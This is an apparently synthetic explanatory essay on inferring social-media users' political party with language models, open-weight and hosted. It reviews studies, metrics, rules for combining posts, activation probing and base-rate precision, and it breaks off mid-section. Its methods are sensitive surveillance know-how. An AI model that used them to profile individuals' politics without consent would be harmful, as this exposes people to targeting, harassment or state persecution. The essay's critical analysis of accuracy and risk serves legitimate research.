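# Political profiling of social-media users with open-weight language models

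## Political profiling before and after language models

Political profiling means using data about an identified person or account to assign them a party, an ideology or a political opinion. Social-media accounts are convenient for this because many are public, they hold years of text, and many carry a real name. Researchers have profiled users from the pages they like, the words they choose and their photographs. Large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text and follow instructions in ordinary language, have made profiling much easier. Some of these models are free to download and run on a private computer.

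### Stated views and inferred views

A Twitter user who writes "liberal" in a profile has stated a political view, so recording it requires no inference. If a user never names a party but argues every week against gun control, readers can infer one from those arguments. Labelling an account Republican because it posts about country music, church and a pickup truck, when it has expressed no political opinion, means inferring a view from behaviour that seems unrelated to politics. The line between political talk and unrelated behaviour is unclear in practice, since a post about electric cars or vaccines could be either.

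Essig and DellaPosta (2024), in *Partisan styles of self-presentation in U.S. Twitter bios*, found openly partisan words in fewer than 2% of Twitter bios, the short self-descriptions at the top of profiles. They deleted those words from the 11,073 bios that had them and trained a classifier (a program that sorts items into categories) on the remaining text. It put 74% of the bios held back for testing on the correct side, a moderate improvement over the roughly 55% it would have scored by answering "liberal" every time. "Christian", "patriot" and "husband" leaned conservative, while "music", "feminist" and "activist" leaned liberal. Everyone in the test had chosen to advertise a side, which probably makes their other words more partisan than the average user's.

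### Why tastes and words go with party

Tastes that are not inherently political can still correlate with political views. DellaPosta, Shi and Macy (2015) found that American liberals are more likely to enjoy jazz, blues and reggae and to read horoscopes, while conservatives prefer gospel and country and more often feel that a child could have made modern art. Their paper, *Why Do Liberals Drink Lattes?*, draws on 22,572 correlations between pairs of answers in the General Social Survey, a long-running American poll. Demographic traits such as age and schooling left much of the pattern unexplained.

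They attribute the rest to a feedback loop. People seek out others like themselves, which sociologists call homophily, and pick up the opinions and habits of those they spend time with. That makes them more alike, so they spend more time together. In a computer simulation of this loop, opinions with no intrinsic connection became correlated, and a tiny demographic effect at the start grew into a wide divide. If this is right, many of the links between taste and party are close to accidents of history. Nobody could deduce them from first principles, so a profiler has to learn them from examples.

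Where people live also helps predict their party. Brown, Cantoni and colleagues (2025), in *Sources and Extent of Rising Partisan Segregation in the U.S.*, followed 143 million voters in the states that record party registration. Democrats and Republicans became more geographically segregated each year from 2008 to 2020, at every scale from congressional districts down to census blocks. New voters made some places more Democratic, and existing voters who left the Democratic party made others more Republican. These changes contributed more than people moving house. Tonin, Lepri and Tizzoni (2025), in *Physical partisan proximity outweighs online ties in predicting US voting outcomes*, found that a county's vote is better predicted by whom its residents meet in person than by their Facebook friendships. In metropolitan areas, the share of graduates best predicted which party's voters residents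 mostly met. A post that reveals where a user lives or whether they have a degree is therefore also some evidence of their party.

Social sorting, the alignment of party with religion, race, education and way of life, appears even in how people write about their mental health. *The Role of Partisan Culture in Mental Health Language Online* (Pendse, Rochford and colleagues, 2025) compared 8,916 Republican users of Reddit's mental-health forums with 8,916 matched Democrats. The Democrats used more clinical language about their distress, and the Republicans wrote more about relationships and life experiences. These average differences between large groups are far from enough to guess one person's party reliably.

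Any single clue to a person's politics is usually weak. Mutz and Rao, in *The Real Reason Liberals Drink Lattes*, surveyed 1,500 Americans and found that liberals do drink more lattes, but that most people of every ideology prefer ordinary brewed coffee. Praet, Guess and colleagues (2022), in *What's Not to Like?*, compared the Facebook pages that liberals and conservatives like, on a scale from 0 (no overlap between the two groups) to 1 (complete overlap). Political pages scored 0.15 and lifestyle pages 0.75. Pages about food, shopping and cars drew almost equally from both groups.

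That result fairly corrects the stereotype, but it does not rule out profiling from lifestyle, because weak clues add up. Suppose a page is 20% more popular among Democrats than among Republicans. If someone is equally likely to belong to either party, learning that they like the page raises the probability that they are a Democrat from 50% to about 55%. Liking ten such pages, if they were independent, would raise the odds to 1.2^10, or roughly 6 to 1, which is a probability of 86%. Real tastes overlap (fans of one country singer tend to like another), so the true gain is smaller.

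### Prediction from Facebook Likes

The best-known demonstration is *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013). The sample was 58,466 American volunteers who had shared their profiles through a Facebook application called myPersonality. They had an average of 170 Likes each, which are clicks of approval for a band, film, brand or anything else with a page.

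The researchers built a table with a row for each user and a column for each of 55,814 Likes, with a 1 where the user had clicked and a 0 elsewhere. They compressed the columns into 100 summary scores using singular-value decomposition, a standard technique that exploits the way some Likes tend to occur together. Then they fitted a logistic regression, a formula that turns the scores into the probability that a user belongs to one of two groups, and tested it on users left out of the fitting.

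For Democrats against Republicans, they reported an "area under the curve" (AUC) of 85%. This means that in 85% of randomly chosen pairs of one Democrat and one Republican, the formula ranks the Democrat as more likely to be a Democrat. Random guessing would get 50%. The AUC is not the percentage of users labelled correctly. Most of the clues were indirect. Fans of the Hello Kitty brand, for instance, were more likely to be Democrats. Fewer than 5% of the users labelled gay had liked an explicitly gay page, so to predict sexual orientation the formula had to rely on popular pages that each carried little information.

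Other researchers extended the idea to language, other countries and faces. In *Twitter Language Use Reflects Psychological Differences between Democrats and Republicans*, Sylwester and Purver (2015) compared over 5,000 followers of each party. They confirmed most of their predictions, including that liberals would swear and talk about feelings more, while conservatives would talk more about religion and achievement. *Parsimonious data* (2017) used Likes on Danish politicians' posts to predict which of nine parties a person would vote for. *Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images* (2021) used photographs instead of records of behaviour. By then political profiling was notorious, largely because of the 2018 scandal over the consultancy Cambridge Analytica.

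### What the accuracy figures measure

A profiler has to account for the base rate, which is the share of the population that actually belongs to a group, but an AUC does not reflect it. Among the volunteers whose political views Kosinski and colleagues knew, 65% were liberal, so a program that labeled everyone liberal would have been right 65% of the time without using any Likes.

Precision is the share of people given a label who actually fit it, and it falls quickly when the group is rare. For example, a classifier might correctly identify 85% of a small opposition party's supporters and 85% of non-supporters. If 500 of 10,000 accounts belong to supporters, it will flag 425 supporters and 1,425 other people, so its precision will be 23%. If half the accounts belonged to supporters, its precision would be 85%.

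Studies of language models mostly report macro F1, a score from 0 to 1. For each group, F1 combines precision with the share of the group's members that the classifier finds. Macro F1 is the unweighted average over the groups, so a small group counts as much as a large one. If a classifier labels everyone in a sample of 90 Democrats and 10 Republicans a Democrat, its accuracy is 90%, but its F1 is about 0.95 for Democrats and 0 for Republicans, so its macro F1 is about 0.47. Guessing at random between two groups of equal size gives a macro F1 of about 0.5.

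### From labelled data to an instruction

A trained classifier needs labelled data from people whose politics the researcher already knows. Getting this data was the hardest part. The Danish team had political Likes from 1.3 million people but could use data from only 659 of them, because only those people had both linked their accounts and said how they would vote. Praet and colleagues asked survey respondents for access to their Facebook data and paid those who agreed, who numbered 1,331 of the 2,711 with an account. Researchers then had to choose the features, fit the model and test it. A classifier fitted to American Likes would have been little help with Danish parties.

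A language model removes most of that work. Its training text already contains many of the associations between words, places, tastes and parties, so a user can supply some posts and ask which party the writer favours. Classifying text this way, without training the model on labelled examples of the task, is called zero-shot inference. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried it on posts from Debate.org and Reddit in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*. They observe that profiling was once limited to data experts with large training sets and now takes only "simple prompts".

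People in the industry had worried about this prospect for some time. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), written mostly at the AI company DeepMind, lists 21 risks. They include the correct inference of private information and, as a separate risk, illegitimate surveillance and censorship.

Before language models, researchers used labeled accounts both to train a classifier and to measure how often it was wrong. Someone who prompts a language model can classify every account without labeled data, but won't know the error rate unless they collect that data anyway.

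### Open-weight and hosted models

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose trained parameters, the numbers that determine its output, anyone can download. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) adds that most models called "open source" are really open-weight, because their developers don't release the training data and code. Meta's Llama 3.1 is an open-weight model, and its 8-billion-parameter version can run on a user's own machine. People can use a hosted model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, only through a service. If a customer submits 100,000 social-media accounts to be sorted by party, the provider can log the requests, refuse them or close the customer's account.

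None of this happens by default with a downloaded model. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that the developer does not see what people do with the weights and cannot recall copies already made. As an intermediate case, someone may run an open-weight model on a specialised hosting service, whose operator knows which model is running and could cooperate with the developer on monitoring. Local use also has benefits, since the privacy that lets a profiler work unobserved also lets a hospital analyse patient records without sending them to anyone.

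Kapoor and colleagues propose judging open-weight models by marginal risk, the harm a technology adds beyond what was possible without it. In political profiling, this depends partly on who uses the model. An American campaign that already holds a register with each voter's party gains little from a model that guesses the party from posts, but someone studying accounts in a country with no such register may gain a lot. Marginal risk also depends on what the model is compared with. Any capable language model removes the need for labels and specialists that the classifiers of 2013 had. An open-weight model also removes the provider who might have noticed the profiling on a hosted model. Bengio and colleagues caution that a series of releases, each with an acceptable marginal risk, can still add up to a large increase in risk.

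### Who wants the labels

Kosinski and colleagues warned in 2013 that companies, governments or a user's Facebook friends might infer views that the user never meant to share, and that even a wrong prediction could threaten someone's freedom or life. Among those who might use such predictions, campaigns, states and harassers matter most here, and they need different things from a political label.

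A campaign wants to label very many people and can tolerate some errors. If it sends a message to 100,000 presumed supporters and a fifth of them aren't supporters, it has wasted some money and annoyed some people, but the mailing may still be worthwhile.

A state that punishes dissent wants a list of opponents. People who oppose it openly are often few, so false positives can outnumber correct matches. In the example above, three of every four people on the list would be there by mistake. A state can tolerate such low precision if officials check each name by hand, or if it does not much care whether it frightens the wrong people.

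A harasser wants to know one person's identity and views, so a model's average accuracy over thousands of users hardly matters. If the account is pseudonymous, the harasser has to find the real person behind it, which is called deanonymisation. A harasser can read a single account without any software, so a model helps mainly with searching thousands of accounts for a target.

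## How a model infers a party from ordinary posts

Lee and colleagues ran the most direct test of zero-shot political profiling. They gave two language models, one hosted and one open-weight, the posts of about 5,500 Americans and asked which party each writer was closer to. They scored posts about politics separately from posts about everything else.

### Where the correct answers came from

Debate.org was a site where one user argued for a proposition and another against it. Users could state their party on their profiles, and 1,776 Republicans and 1,735 Democrats had done so. Those 3,511 people wrote 22,265 arguments in 18,602 debates. The user who opened a debate filed it under one of 23 categories. The researchers treated Politics as political and the other 22 categories, including Religion, Cars and Fashion, as general. A "text" in this half of the study is everything one user wrote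 in one debate.

Reddit profiles have no field for party, so the team inferred it from activity in two partisan forums, r/Conservative and r/democrats. In September 2024 they collected the comments on the month's 1,000 most popular posts in each forum. They dropped anyone whose comments had a negative average vote score, then drew 1,000 people at random from each side. For each person they gathered up to 100 recent comments from anywhere on Reddit except those two forums. Most comments are very short, so they joined each person's comments in a forum into a single text. That left 45,960 texts by 1,992 people. GPT-4o sorted the forums into the same 23 categories based on their descriptions.

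Five of the researchers checked the Reddit labels by reading 50 comments from the two partisan forums and guessing each writer's side. They were right 85% of the time on average, and their majority vote was right 92% of the time. These figures are not comparable with the models' scores, because the models never received comments from those two forums. The study did not measure how well people do at the models' task, so it does not show whether a model beats a patient human reader.

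Like the Twitter users who advertised a side in their bios, these people are probably easier to classify than most.

### One text at a time

The hosted model was the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and the open-weight model was Llama-3.1-8B. Each model had to label every text "Republican" or "Democratic" and rate its confidence as a whole number from 1 to 5. It could not answer "neither" or "can't tell", so it assigned a party even to a comment about a broken dishwasher. Llama often returned badly formatted answers until the researchers showed it two labelled sample statements, so its results are not strictly zero-shot.

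On single texts of all kinds, GPT-4o had a macro F1 of 0.647 on Debate.org and 0.624 on Reddit, while Llama had 0.619 on Debate.org and 0.534 on Reddit. Guessing would score about 0.5, so one text is weak evidence of a user's party, and Llama's labels for single Reddit texts were barely better than guessing.

GPT-4o's F1 score rose with its confidence, from around 0.5 at the lowest level to above 0.8 at the highest. Llama's accuracy also rose with its confidence. Most Reddit texts got low confidence scores, as one would expect of casual chat.

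The researchers also trained conventional classifiers on 80% of the data and tested them on the remaining 20%, repeating this five times with a different fifth held out each time. The best of these scored 0.612 on general Debate.org texts and 0.579 on general Reddit texts. GPT-4o scored 0.619 and 0.606, and Llama scored 0.595 and 0.520. GPT-4o's lead on Debate.org was too small to count as a real difference, and Llama scored below the best conventional classifier on both sites. Llama's results on single general texts therefore contradict the paper's summary, which describes language models as "significantly outperforming" the older methods. Llama's only advantage on these texts was that it needed almost no labelled data.

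### From several texts to one person

A profiler wants to label a person, and most people write more than one text. Lee and colleagues tried three rules for combining a user's texts into one prediction about that user.

- **Majority vote** picks whichever party the model named more often.
- **The confidence-weighted mean** counts each Republican label as 1 and each Democratic label as 0. It multiplies each label by its confidence, adds up the results and divides by the sum of the confidences. A score above 0.5 means Republican.
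- **The maximum-confidence rule** discards every text except those with the highest confidence the model gave for that user, and takes a majority vote among the ones left.

Suppose a model labels someone's posts about cooking, football and phone repair Democratic, with confidences of 1, 2 and 1, and the same person's posts about farming and school prayer Republican, with confidences of 5 and 4. Majority vote gives Democratic, three to two, because it counts all five labels equally, even though the three Democratic ones were little better than guesses. The weighted mean gives Republican, because the Republican labels have 9 of the 13 total confidence points, or about 0.69. The maximum-confidence rule also gives Republican, because the label with the highest confidence is Republican.

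The maximum-confidence rule raised GPT-4o's F1 on general Reddit texts from 0.606 for single texts to 0.799 for users. That is only slightly below the 0.829 the model scored on texts from political forums. On Debate.org the gain for general texts was smaller, from 0.619 to 0.685. One likely reason is that the average Debate.org user had about five general texts to combine, compared with about 21 for the average Reddit user.

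The maximum-confidence rule used an average of 2.4 of those 21 texts, and the rest did not affect the final label. Someone who avoids politics in twenty forums may therefore still be easy to classify from what they write in another.

A forum counts as "general" if it was not filed under Politics, and the general categories include r/AskLibertarians and r/Anarcho_Capitalism (under Philosophy), r/climateskeptics (Science) and r/MarchAgainstNazis (Society). The 0.799 therefore applies to people posting outside forums labelled as political, some of whom were plainly talking about politics there.

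### How the open-weight model compares

Llama's user-level scores are in the paper's supplement. The table gives macro F1 for general texts in the same five-part test used for the trained classifiers.

| General texts only | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B | Best trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate.org, single text | 0.619 | 0.595 | 0.612 |
| Debate.org, user, majority vote | 0.632 | 0.612 | 0.599 |
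| Debate.org, user, weighted mean | 0.650 | 0.619 | – |
| Debate.org, user, maximum confidence | 0.649 | 0.617 | – |
| Reddit, single text | 0.606 | 0.520 | 0.579 |
| Reddit, user, majority vote | 0.642 | 0.529 | 0.619 |
| Reddit, user, weighted mean | 0.693 | 0.589 | – |
| Reddit, user, maximum confidence | 0.689 | 0.640 | – |

GPT-4o's score of 0.689 for Reddit users is well below the 0.799 above, even though its score for single texts is the same in both tests. The five-way split probably left fewer texts per user to combine, so Llama's 0.640 should be compared with 0.689.

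On Reddit, Llama beat the trained classifiers only under the maximum-confidence rule. The researchers used only a majority vote for those classifiers, saying that they produce no confidence scores. But one of them, a logistic regression, produces a probability for every text, which could have served as a confidence score. The comparison is probably somewhat unfair to the older methods.

A second test in the supplement is kinder to Llama. People bring up elections in football forums, so the researchers trained a filter on half the users to recognise political writing, and removed whatever it caught from the other half's general texts. On the Reddit texts that remained, Llama scored 0.528 for single texts and 0.745 for users under the maximum-confidence rule. GPT-4o scored 0.578 and 0.722. With only about 1,000 users in the test, a gap of 0.023 could easily be chance, but a small model that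 anyone can download did about as well as OpenAI's flagship of the time. (The filter was mediocre on Reddit, with a macro F1 of 0.673, so some political writing certainly got through.)

The rule for combining texts affected Llama's score more than GPT-4o's. If a model were right about 60% of texts and its errors were independent, a majority vote over 21 texts would be right about 83% of the time. But in the filtered Reddit test, Llama's majority vote scored 0.502, which is no better than chance and lower than its score for single texts. This is plausibly because Llama defaults to the same party whenever a text contains no clue, so those answers outvote the few informative ones. Weighting answers by confidence would correct for that, and it raised the score to 0.646.

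### Which topics reveal a party

Lee and colleagues also scored each category separately. With GPT-4o and the maximum-confidence rule, the F1 for Debate.org users' arguments was 0.750 for politics, 0.742 for religion, 0.698 for science and 0.687 for health. Arguments about sports, music, fashion and movies were much less revealing. This resembles the pattern that Praet and colleagues found in Facebook Likes.

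The ranking of topics was fairly stable across models and sites. Categories that were easy for GPT-4o were usually easy for Llama, with a correlation of 0.76 on Debate.org and 0.84 on Reddit (1 would be perfect agreement). GPT-4o's rankings on the two sites correlated at 0.67. Entertainment was more revealing on Reddit than on Debate.org, where the arguments date from 2007 to 2018. The researchers suggest that this is because the Reddit data is newer and lifestyle has become more political.

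A topic might reveal party because its language resembles political language, or because the people who discuss it may also discuss politics and bring their vocabulary along. To test the first idea, the researchers converted texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and measured how close each category was to Politics. To test the second, they divided the number of users active in both a category and Politics by the number active in either. On Debate.org, both measures correlated positively with accuracy (0.57 and 0.63, respectively). However, there were only 22 categories, and the two explanations are hard to separate because politically active users change the language used in a forum.

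### Which words reveal a party

The researchers scored each word in a category by averaging GPT-4o's confidence over all the texts in that category that contained the word. The average was low for "penny" in Economics, "foods" in Health, "space" in Science and "car" in Cars. It was high for "tax" in Economics, "abortion" in Health, "climate" in Science, "Tesla" in Cars, "boomer" in Entertainment and "Taylor Swift" in Music. GPT-4o also labelled texts correctly more often when they contained high-confidence words.

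Some of these words are informative because one side uses them more. To measure this, the researchers calculated each word's share of all the words Republicans used, then divided it by the sum of the word's Republican and Democratic shares. A result of 1 means only Republicans used the word, and 0.5 means both sides used it equally often. Democrats on Reddit accounted for most mentions of "EV", "Rivian" (a maker of electric trucks) and "Taylor Swift".

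Republicans and Democrats on Debate.org used other high-confidence words, such as "abortion" and "minimum wage", about equally often. Using the word "abortion" is therefore almost no evidence of a user's party, but people take sides on the subject, and the rest of the sentence usually shows which side the user is on. For example, "abortion is healthcare" and "abortion ends a life" both contain the word but suggest opposite parties. Unlike a language model, a classifier that only counts words needs enough labelled examples to learn what "healthcare" and "life" imply here.

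This is a reasonable account, but the evidence for it is indirect. A text that mentions abortion probably contains other political clues, and averaging over texts cannot show which of them determined the label. The direct test would be to delete the word and see whether the label changes. *GraphProfiler* (2026) reports a similar experiment with whole posts, using a program that infers traits such as age, income and occupation and cites the posts behind each inference. Removing the cited posts lowered the program's success rate substantially more than removing the same number at random. This fits the finding on Reddit that a few texts determine the label, though it concerns other traits.

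### What the model computes but does not report

Llama's answers may understate what can be extracted from the model. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) gave the same Llama-3.1-8B model 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress, one at a time, and asked for the author's party. It was right 64.4% of the time, which is low for people whose job is partisan politics, but many of the tweets had no political content. Tam cites one in which Senator Rand Paul wishes everyone a happy Festivus.

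Tam then examined the model's internal calculations. Llama processes text in 32 successive layers, each of which produces a list of 4,096 numbers. For every layer, Tam trained a logistic regression to predict the author's party from those numbers, a technique known as probing. In the first few layers, the probes were not much better than chance, with an AUC between 0.53 and 0.70. The AUC had passed 0.92 by layer 14 and was about 0.945 at the last layer.

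An AUC is more forgiving than an accuracy figure when tweets contain no clue. The probe also learned from labelled tweets, which Llama did not have when answering. If tweets by the same politician were in both the training and the test data, the probe may partly have learned to recognise individual writers. Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest that the model represents a good deal of partisan information that does not appear in its answers. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read these internal numbers, while a hosted service normally returns only text. A profiler would again need labelled examples to use them, so this is a way for a well-resourced user to do better than Lee and colleagues did with Llama.

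### Other ways of combining posts

Voting labels each text separately, then combines the labels. Another approach is to give the model some of the person's history before it judges a new post. *Exploiting contextual information to improve stance detection in informal political discourse* (Sucu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on posts from politics.com, an old discussion forum whose users had stated their affiliation. A model summarised each user's earlier posts, then received that summary with a new post and labelled the post left or right.

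The researchers tested seven models from 2024 and 2025, including open-weight ones from Meta, Mistral and Alibaba. The models labelled 34% to 43% of 200 posts correctly without the summary and 54% to 74% with it. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 rose from 41.5% to 72%. Models were allowed to answer "unknown", but this always counted as wrong because every writer in the test had declared a side, so the low scores without the summary do not mean that the models did worse than guessing.

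I would not take the improvement as evidence that the models became better at interpreting posts. Each summary included a guess at the user's overall leaning, and a model could simply repeat that guess for every new post. If so, the second set of figures comes close to measuring how well the models predict a user's overall leaning, and the results are respectable. The models also needed few posts, reaching 66% accuracy with a user's ten most political posts and 70% with fifty.

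Newer systems form guesses about a user and check them against further evidence. *What Your Posts Reveal* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes Argus, a program that forms a hypothesis about a user, looks for support in other posts, images or map searches, and then keeps or drops the hypothesis. In a test on 50 invented users with 28 private attributes each, Argus scored 0.55 and the best simpler system 0.44, on a scale that gives more credit for specific and sensitive details. The gain was largest where the clues were spread over several posts. The researchers planted those clues, so the test shows that a program can combine scattered evidence, but not how much of it real people's posts contain. The score covers all the attributes together, so it doesn't show how accurate Argus is on politics.

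### Newer models

GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B both date from 2024, and nobody appears to have published a replication of this experiment on a 2026 model, open-weight or hosted. *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs* (Hilbig, 2026) comes closest. It compares five open-weight models, run on a single laptop, with four commercial services on 34 text-classification tasks from political science, such as deciding whether a tweet was uncivil or which policy area a manifesto sentence belonged to.

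Averaged over all the tasks, Google's open-weight Gemma 4 31B had an F1 of 0.648, compared with 0.660 for OpenAI's gpt-5.5 and 0.668 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The gap almost disappeared on simple tasks with few possible labels, where the best open-weight model on each task scored 0.735 and the best commercial one 0.740. Choosing between two parties also involves few labels, so open-weight models might come close to commercial ones there too.

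None of the 34 tasks involves identifying the author's party. Several involve identifying a stance, such as whether a tweet supports or opposes the Supreme Court justice Brett Kavanaugh. On that task, gpt-5.5 scored 0.954. When someone posts about politics, their stances are strong evidence of their party. Hilbig's results are much less informative about someone who posts about trucks and skincare, because a model would have to rely on associations between those topics and party instead of stated opinions.

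*Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026) had models rate how partisan 250 news segments were. Ratings from two open-weight models, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-V3.1, accounted for about 75% of the variation in human ratings, compared with 82% to 84% for GPT-4o and two other closed models. The study tested how well models judge a text and did not try to identify the politics of the person behind it.

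I suspect a current open-weight model would clearly beat Llama-3.1-8B at inferring party, because Llama-3.1-8B was small even for 2024 and Tam's probe suggests that it left a lot of information unused. I am less sure whether the best models of 2026 would improve much on GPT-4o's 0.799, because no model can infer a party from posts that contain no evidence of it.

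## How far the accuracy figures can be trusted

Lee and colleagues tested their models on almost equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats, all of whom had named a party on their profile or won approval in a partisan forum. They warn that such people are more willing than average to show their politics, so the scores may not hold for the wider public. Someone profiling a whole population will mostly encounter people who have never declared a side, and the two parties will rarely be evenly represented.

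### Politicians, partisans and ordinary users

By the early 2010s, researchers had already published accuracies above 90% for systems that classify Twitter users by party. Cohen and Ruths (2013), in *Classifying Political Orientation on Twitter*, suspected that these figures, including some of their own, depended on which users were tested. They assembled three groups of Americans and collected up to 1,000 recent tweets from each person.

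Two of the groups were easy to assemble. One was governors and members of Congress, and the other was users whose profiles named a party or ideology. The third group came from 10,000 users whose profiles gave no political hint. Five paid online workers read up to ten of each user's tweets containing political hashtags that both parties used about equally, then guessed the user's party. A user stayed in the study only if at least three workers agreed.

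Cohen and Ruths then trained and tested the same kind of classifier within each group. The last column below shows the score from assigning everyone to the group's larger party.

| Group | Users | Accuracy | Larger party for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians | 397 | 91% | 51% |
| Users who named a side in their profile | 1,837 | 84% | 53% |
| Users who discussed politics without naming a side | 262 | 68% | 60% |

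For users who had not named a side, the classifier was only 8 points better than calling everyone a Democrat. A likely reason is that the two sides wrote about more similar things than Republican and Democratic politicians did. The topics that Cohen and Ruths associated with each party overlapped by 61% among undeclared users, compared with 37% among politicians. The small number of training examples probably does not explain the result, because the group of politicians was not much larger, and a classifier trained on the 1,837 declared partisans still reached only 69% on the undeclared users.

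Even 68% probably overstates the classifier's accuracy on the general public. The 262 users were under 3% of the original 10,000, and most of the others had posted too little about politics for anyone to label them. Cohen and Ruths thought it "virtually impossible" to get good labels for people who never mention politics, so they could not measure the classifier's accuracy on those users.

Their classifier relied largely on counts of words and hashtags, and a modern language model would probably do better on the same tweets. But people who write less about politics leave less evidence of their views for either a model or a human reader.

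### Labels from badges and forums

Lee and colleagues labelled Reddit users by the partisan forum where their comments were well received. Human readers mostly agreed with those labels, but the method selects a particular kind of partisan. *Classification without (Proper) Representation* (Alkiek, Zhang and Jurgens, 2022) compared three ways of finding political users on Reddit: by a badge beside their name, such as "Reagan Republican", by a statement such as "I only vote Republican", or by comments in any of 24 partisan communities. The third way found by far the most users.

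These methods found mostly different people. Conservatives outnumbered liberals nearly three to one among users with badges, but liberals were the larger group among users who stated their politics in a sentence.

Alkiek and colleagues trained a text classifier on badge wearers. Its AUC was 0.71 on other badge wearers, 0.61 on people who had stated their politics in a sentence and 0.55 on people labelled by forum, where 0.5 is chance. None of the classifiers they tried scored above 0.60 across all the users. These numbers understate what is possible now, because the study used an older language model and at most 20 comments per person. Lee and colleagues used only one kind of label on each site, so their accuracy figures may not hold for users labelled in other ways. They found that a stricter threshold for approval on Reddit hardly changed their results. This makes it less likely that wrongly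 labelled users distorted the score, but it does not show how accurate the predictions are for people who avoid partisan forums.

All these studies also removed people who were hard to classify. Alkiek and colleagues excluded anyone who commented in communities on both sides, and Cohen and Ruths excluded users whose politics the workers could not agree on. This is reasonable when a researcher needs clean labels, but a profiler will also encounter the people they excluded. Some of them hold conservative views on immigration and liberal ones on health care, and others have no settled politics. Alkiek and colleagues also found a small group who repeatedly declared opposite affiliations at almost the same time. These users brought up politics unusually often, so their posts would give a classifier plenty of partisan language even though they had no stable party.

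People often disagree about single posts as well. For *Target Stance Extraction with LLMs in Complex Political Discussions*, three trained assistants read comments from r/NeutralPolitics, a strictly moderated forum for political debate, and recorded what each comment was about and which side it took. Their agreement was 0.48 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers then tested models only on comments where two assistants had agreed and an expert had confirmed the label. Choosing from four possible answers, GPT-4.1 identified the stance correctly 81% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B did so 68% of the time. Both figures would probably be lower on the comments the assistants disagreed about, though those comments may not have a correct answer.

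### Other countries and languages

Most of this evidence concerns Americans writing in English, who usually choose between two parties, while a profiler in Germany has to consider at least six. In *Ideology Prediction of German Political Texts*, Schneider, Steuber and colleagues (2026) trained several downloadable models on parliamentary debates and on the parties' answers to the Wahl-O-Mat, an official questionnaire that helps voters find a party. They tested the best three on 535,200 tweets by 597 members of the Bundestag, the German parliament, divided equally among the parties.

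Accuracy was between 50% and 65% for short tweets and above 80% for tweets of 50 words or more. Guessing at random among six parties would be right 17% of the time, so these are strong results. But the writers were professional politicians, and the researchers had filtered out tweets that were not political. Cohen and Ruths got their 91% in much the same setting. Fifty words is also long for a tweet, since the standard 280-character limit fits roughly 40 words of German.

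Schneider and colleagues trained their models for German politics. Without such training, zero-shot inference needs a model that already knows the country's politics. Yeste, Greco and colleagues (2026), in *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?*, checked this for gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, by asking it 20 times about the leader of each of Spain's three main parties. It named the right party every time and put the leaders in a sensible order from left to right.

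The model's knowledge was dated, however. When it played left-wing, centrist and right-wing Spaniards reacting to posts, its ranking of the leaders by preference matched every monthly survey up to June 2024, when its training data ends. From 2025 the match weakened among right-wing respondents. Yeste and colleagues did not ask the model to label real users, so this is only indirect evidence about profiling. It suggests that profiles of Spaniards made with an old downloaded model may reflect the politics of the year it was trained, because the model does not change unless its user replaces or retrains it.

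### From a balanced test to a million accounts

Suppose that 2% of one million accounts belong to a group that someone wants to find, and that a classifier is right about 80% of members and 80% of non-members. It correctly flags 16,000 of the 20,000 members, but it also flags 20% of the 980,000 non-members, or 196,000 accounts. Only 16,000 of the 212,000 flagged accounts belong to members, a precision of about 7.5%.

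In general, if *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of members that the classifier flags and *f* the share of non-members that it flags, then

precision = *s* × *b* / (*s* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*)).

When *b* is 2%, there are 49 non-members for every member, so even a small *f* produces many false positives. A classifier that finds 80% of the members can reach 50% precision only if it wrongly flags no more than about 1.6% of non-members.

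If the million people were split evenly between two parties, the classifier's precision would be 80%, the same as its accuracy. A balanced test uses this same even split.

Real electorates also contain people who favour neither party. Suppose that 300,000 of the million lean towards each party and 400,000 towards neither, and that the classifier has to choose a party for everyone, as the models in Lee and colleagues' study did. If it is still right about 80% of the people who have a party, and splits the unaligned people evenly, it will call 500,000 people Democrats. Of these, 240,000 are Democrats, 60,000 are Republicans and 200,000 are neither, so the precision is 48%.

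A profiler can improve precision by keeping only the model's most confident labels. Suppose the classifier is highly confident about 10% of members and 10% of non-members, and labels 95% of those accounts correctly in each group. It would then flag 1,900 members and 4,900 non-members.

| One million accounts | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two equal parties, 80% right | 400,000 | 100,000 | 80% |
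| Two parties plus 40% unaligned, 80% right about partisans | 240,000 | 260,000 | 48% |
| Group of 2%, 80% right | 16,000 | 196,000 | 7.5% |
| Group of 2%, most confident tenth, 95% right | 1,900 | 4,900 | 28% |
| Group of 2%, most confident tenth, 99% right | 1,980 | 980 | 67% |

But the profiler then misses more than 18,000 of the 20,000 members, and the 95% figure is optimistic on present evidence. GPT-4o's most confident labels for single texts had an F1 somewhat above 0.8. Alkiek and colleagues found that keeping only confident predictions barely improved their classifiers' precision. The results from Lee and colleagues are newer and come from stronger models, so a model's confidence is probably a better guide to accuracy now than it was in 2022. But the users a model is most confident about are likely to be those who write most openly about politics, and a simple search would identify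 many of them.

### Why totals can be right when individual labels are wrong

Opinion researchers need totals, and some errors cancel out when they add up many labels. If a model mistakes 100 Democrats for Republicans and 100 Republicans for Democrats, the total for each party is still correct even though 200 people are mislabelled.

In *Artificially Intelligent Opinion Polling*, Cerina and Duch (2025) used a language model to poll people without interviewing them. They collected tweets that mentioned Trump or Biden before the 2020 American election. They gave GPT-3.5, a hosted model from OpenAI, ten tweets and some profile details for each of 4,459 users, and asked it to estimate the user's age, sex, ethnicity, income, education and vote. They also paid online workers to label the same sample.

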